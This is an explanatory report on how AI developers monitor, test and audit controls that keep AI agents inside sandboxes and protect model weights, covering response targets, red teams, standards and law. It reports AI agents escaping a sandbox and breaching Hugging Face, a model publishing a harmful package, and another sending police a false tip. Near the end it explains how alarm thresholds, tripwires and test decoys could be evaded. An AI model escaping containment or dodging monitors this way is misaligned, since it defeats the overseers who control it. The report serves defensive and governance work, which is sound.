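The more reliable an alarm is, the more sensible it is to let it stop a run automatically. A tripwire could suspend a run immediately. If the 1 percent monitor did the same, it would interrupt 1,000 harmless sessions a day, so a person should usually review its alarms first.

After July 2026, OpenAI set two 30-minute targets. Its monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing. If the alert is severe, staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a real problem or pause the activity. The people who receive the alert may end the experiment themselves.

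Staff are now expected to treat uncertainty as a reason to stop a test. This reverses the default on 27 June, when they let a suspicious test continue. OpenAI is also defining which behaviour staff must escalate, and who may isolate systems, notify affected outsiders or approve a restart.

Together, the two targets allow up to an hour. That would have been soon enough in July, when more than 30 hours passed between the escape and the breach of Hugging Face, but too late for the harmful package that Anthropic's Mythos 5 published, which ran on 15 systems in about an hour. OpenAI's incident report does not show how often its staff meet the targets.

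A monitor that has stopped working produces no alarms, and its silence can be mistaken for a lack of misbehaviour. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies therefore want shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering as well as misbehaviour. Before restarting agents, operators should check that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms all work. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that runs should start or resume only once the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the risk.

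The guide also has a category for near-misses, which are events that did not become incidents but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A blocked escape attempt could count as a near-miss. Recording near-misses gives staff many more cases to learn from than completed break-ins do.

### Attacking the controls on purpose

In the simplest test, described earlier, a test machine tries to reach forbidden destinations. It should also make one permitted connection, because otherwise a machine with a loose cable would pass every check. Staff should then confirm that the right alarms went off.

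Several failed attempts are weak evidence that a route is closed. On 6 July 2026, after OpenAI had rebuilt its package mirror, three early attempts to reach the internet through it failed. Agents got through about 35 hours later. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the largest p that fits n failures at the usual 95 percent confidence level comes from:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = 3      p = 63%
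n = 300    p = 1%
```

Even 300 attempts would mean little if they all used the same method. An agent learns from its failures and tries something else, so testers have to vary their methods too. Calculating which systems can reach which, as described earlier, covers routes through flaws that no tester has found yet.

Access reviews apply the same idea to people. The reviewer lists everyone who can read a checkpoint, asks why each person needs access, and tries to log in with the account of someone who has left. For something as valuable as weights, the reviewer should check every account rather than a sample. If 5 of 200 accounts have access they should have lost, a random sample of 20 has a 59 percent chance of missing all 5.

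Red teams are people or AI systems that act as attackers and look for combinations of weaknesses that a checklist misses. The agencies recommend that operators have both people and AI attack their controls and monitors before relying on them, but use AI only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. An AI red team is a capable agent instructed to break out, so it needs its own sandbox.

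How often to test depends on how often the system changes. A gap that can open at any time will stay open for 12 hours on average before a daily probe finds it. Probing after every change can reduce that to minutes. OpenAI plans to test continuously with attacks by its own models, but its existing security teams were still making the first assessments when it published its incident report in August.

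### A control that exists and a control that holds

Much of what auditors receive is evidence that a control exists, which is cheaper to collect than evidence that it stops an attack.

| Control | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Role limits on weights | The list of roles and permissions | An evaluator's account tries to read a checkpoint, and the store refuses |
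| Filter on outgoing traffic | The firewall rules | Forbidden connections fail while a permitted one works |
| Approval by two people | The written policy | An export with one approval fails, even for an administrator |
| Monitoring | A dashboard and a staff rota | Staff notice a planted attack and respond in time |
| Emergency stop | Written instructions | In an unannounced drill, the last connection closes within the time promised |

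NIST's guide for assessing security controls describes three methods: examining documents, interviewing staff and testing. The first two mostly provide the evidence in the middle column. They are still necessary, because a test can't show who is responsible for a control or whether the company will maintain it next year.

An assurance case combines both types of evidence in one argument. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information (ITSP.10.171-01)*, which is not specific to AI, treats such cases as important evidence of compliance. For a sandbox, the main claim might be that no agent can send data to the internet. Supporting claims would cover the filters, the name server and the mirror, each with its own test results and date. A reader can see which part of the argument fails if staff reconnect the mirror.

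### Standards an auditor can use

An auditor needs a list of requirements to test against. The most specific list for weights is RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026). Its 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a company could implement them step by step within six to 12 months.

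RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Many companies and auditors already know the catalogue, so they don't have to learn a new system. According to MATS, an AI safety research programme, the draft SL5 standard also builds on the catalogue, partly so that companies already following it can see exactly what SL5 adds.

The table shows four controls from the catalogue, with a question that an auditor of a weight store could ask about each.

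| Area | Control | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Access | AC-6, least privilege | Which accounts can read this checkpoint, and for which task? |
| Network | SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | What happens when a test machine tries to send out a large dummy file? |
| Audit | AU-6, review of audit records | Who examined last week's alarms, and what did they do? |
| Changes | CM-5, access restrictions for change | Can one person open a route out of the weight store? |

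The number of controls a developer has in place is a poor measure of its security. A developer with 261 of the 262 controls could still have its weights stolen if the missing one left attackers a route to them.

NIST is writing its own AI overlays, which select and adapt controls from the catalogue for particular uses. All four controls in the table appear in a draft outline from January (NIST, 2026). NIST plans an overview and four overlays, all to be finished in 2027 if resources allow. It scheduled drafts of the overview and the first overlay for April to June 2026.

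That first overlay covers predictive AI, such as systems that forecast when machines will need repair or screen job applicants. The overlay for AI developers comes third, and the one for agents fourth. In the outline, NIST also assumes that the AI system needs only "moderate" protection, the middle of the US government's three levels, though it has asked for comments on that assumption. RAND's list is more useful for a developer that wants to protect frontier weights now.

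Auditors also need instructions on how to check each requirement. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives procedures for auditing companies that develop, train and distribute models. The agencies' ten practices cover test environments better than these general standards do, but the practices are voluntary.

### What the law demands

Most current law requires developers to describe their security, and does much less to make anyone test it.

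The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, a developer must state which attackers its security should withstand, including at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as a theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

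California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. Developers face fines if they break their published framework or make materially false statements about following it, but they do not have to hire an outside auditor. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar disclosure rules and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

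The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also calls for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor under any of these arrangements could still spend most of the time reviewing documents, unless the rules or the contract require tests of the controls.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to check AI developers' security more thoroughly. It draws on expert interviews and seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Under its strictest model, a government body can inspect developers in person, require quarterly risk reports and run its own penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. This model also protects whistleblowers. In two milder models, independent assessors audit companies that want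 to sell to the government or earn an industry certificate.

Of the four models, the strictest is expected to give the most security, including against states, at the highest cost to companies. Self-regulation is rated lowest on security. These ratings are judgments drawn from other industries. No country has tried the strictest model on AI developers, but it is the only one that makes government penetration tests compulsory. Under self-regulation, the government could offer such tests, but developers could decline them. A control can be in place and still fail, which is a good reason to make testing compulsory.

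### What outsiders still cannot see

Outsiders don't know how well the leading developers would do in such a test. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times cited two unnamed people in reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is right, both companies are roughly where RAND's August list would put them, and well short of what RAND thinks is needed against leading states. But "just below SL3" could mean that a company is missing a few documents or that it has left a route to the weights open.

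Failures can also go undetected or unreported for months. The Mitiga executive writes that one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip that went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. He counts about 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, but his own tally puts the likely total at over 80.

The US government asks developers to submit their most powerful models for a cybersecurity assessment 30 days before release, but does not plan to publish the framework it uses. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* acknowledges critics' objection that nobody accepts secret safety tests for cars or medicines, but argues that the science is too young for a real certificate of safety and that what the government learns about cyber attack and defence is worth keeping private.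 The second argument justifies withholding results that would help attackers, but it is a weaker reason to keep the assessment questions secret.

Developers have a similar reason for secrecy. A thief who knew that the volume alarm was set at 10 gigabytes a day could avoid triggering it by sending 9. An intruder with a list of tripwires would know which files to avoid, and a red team's report might describe a route that staff have not yet closed. The names of the people who approve exports would help anyone planning to bribe or threaten them. Published details may also end up in the training data of future models, which could then recognise the decoys in their own tests.

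A developer could publish much else without helping an attacker, including which attackers an audit assumed, which systems it covered, who carried it out and who paid for it. Once repairs were complete, the developer could also say how many serious weaknesses the testers found and how long the repairs took. OpenAI could publish how often its staff met the two 30-minute targets. The auditor would see the thresholds, the decoys and the full report under a confidentiality agreement, and would need the right to tell a regulator if the developer left a serious weakness unfixed.
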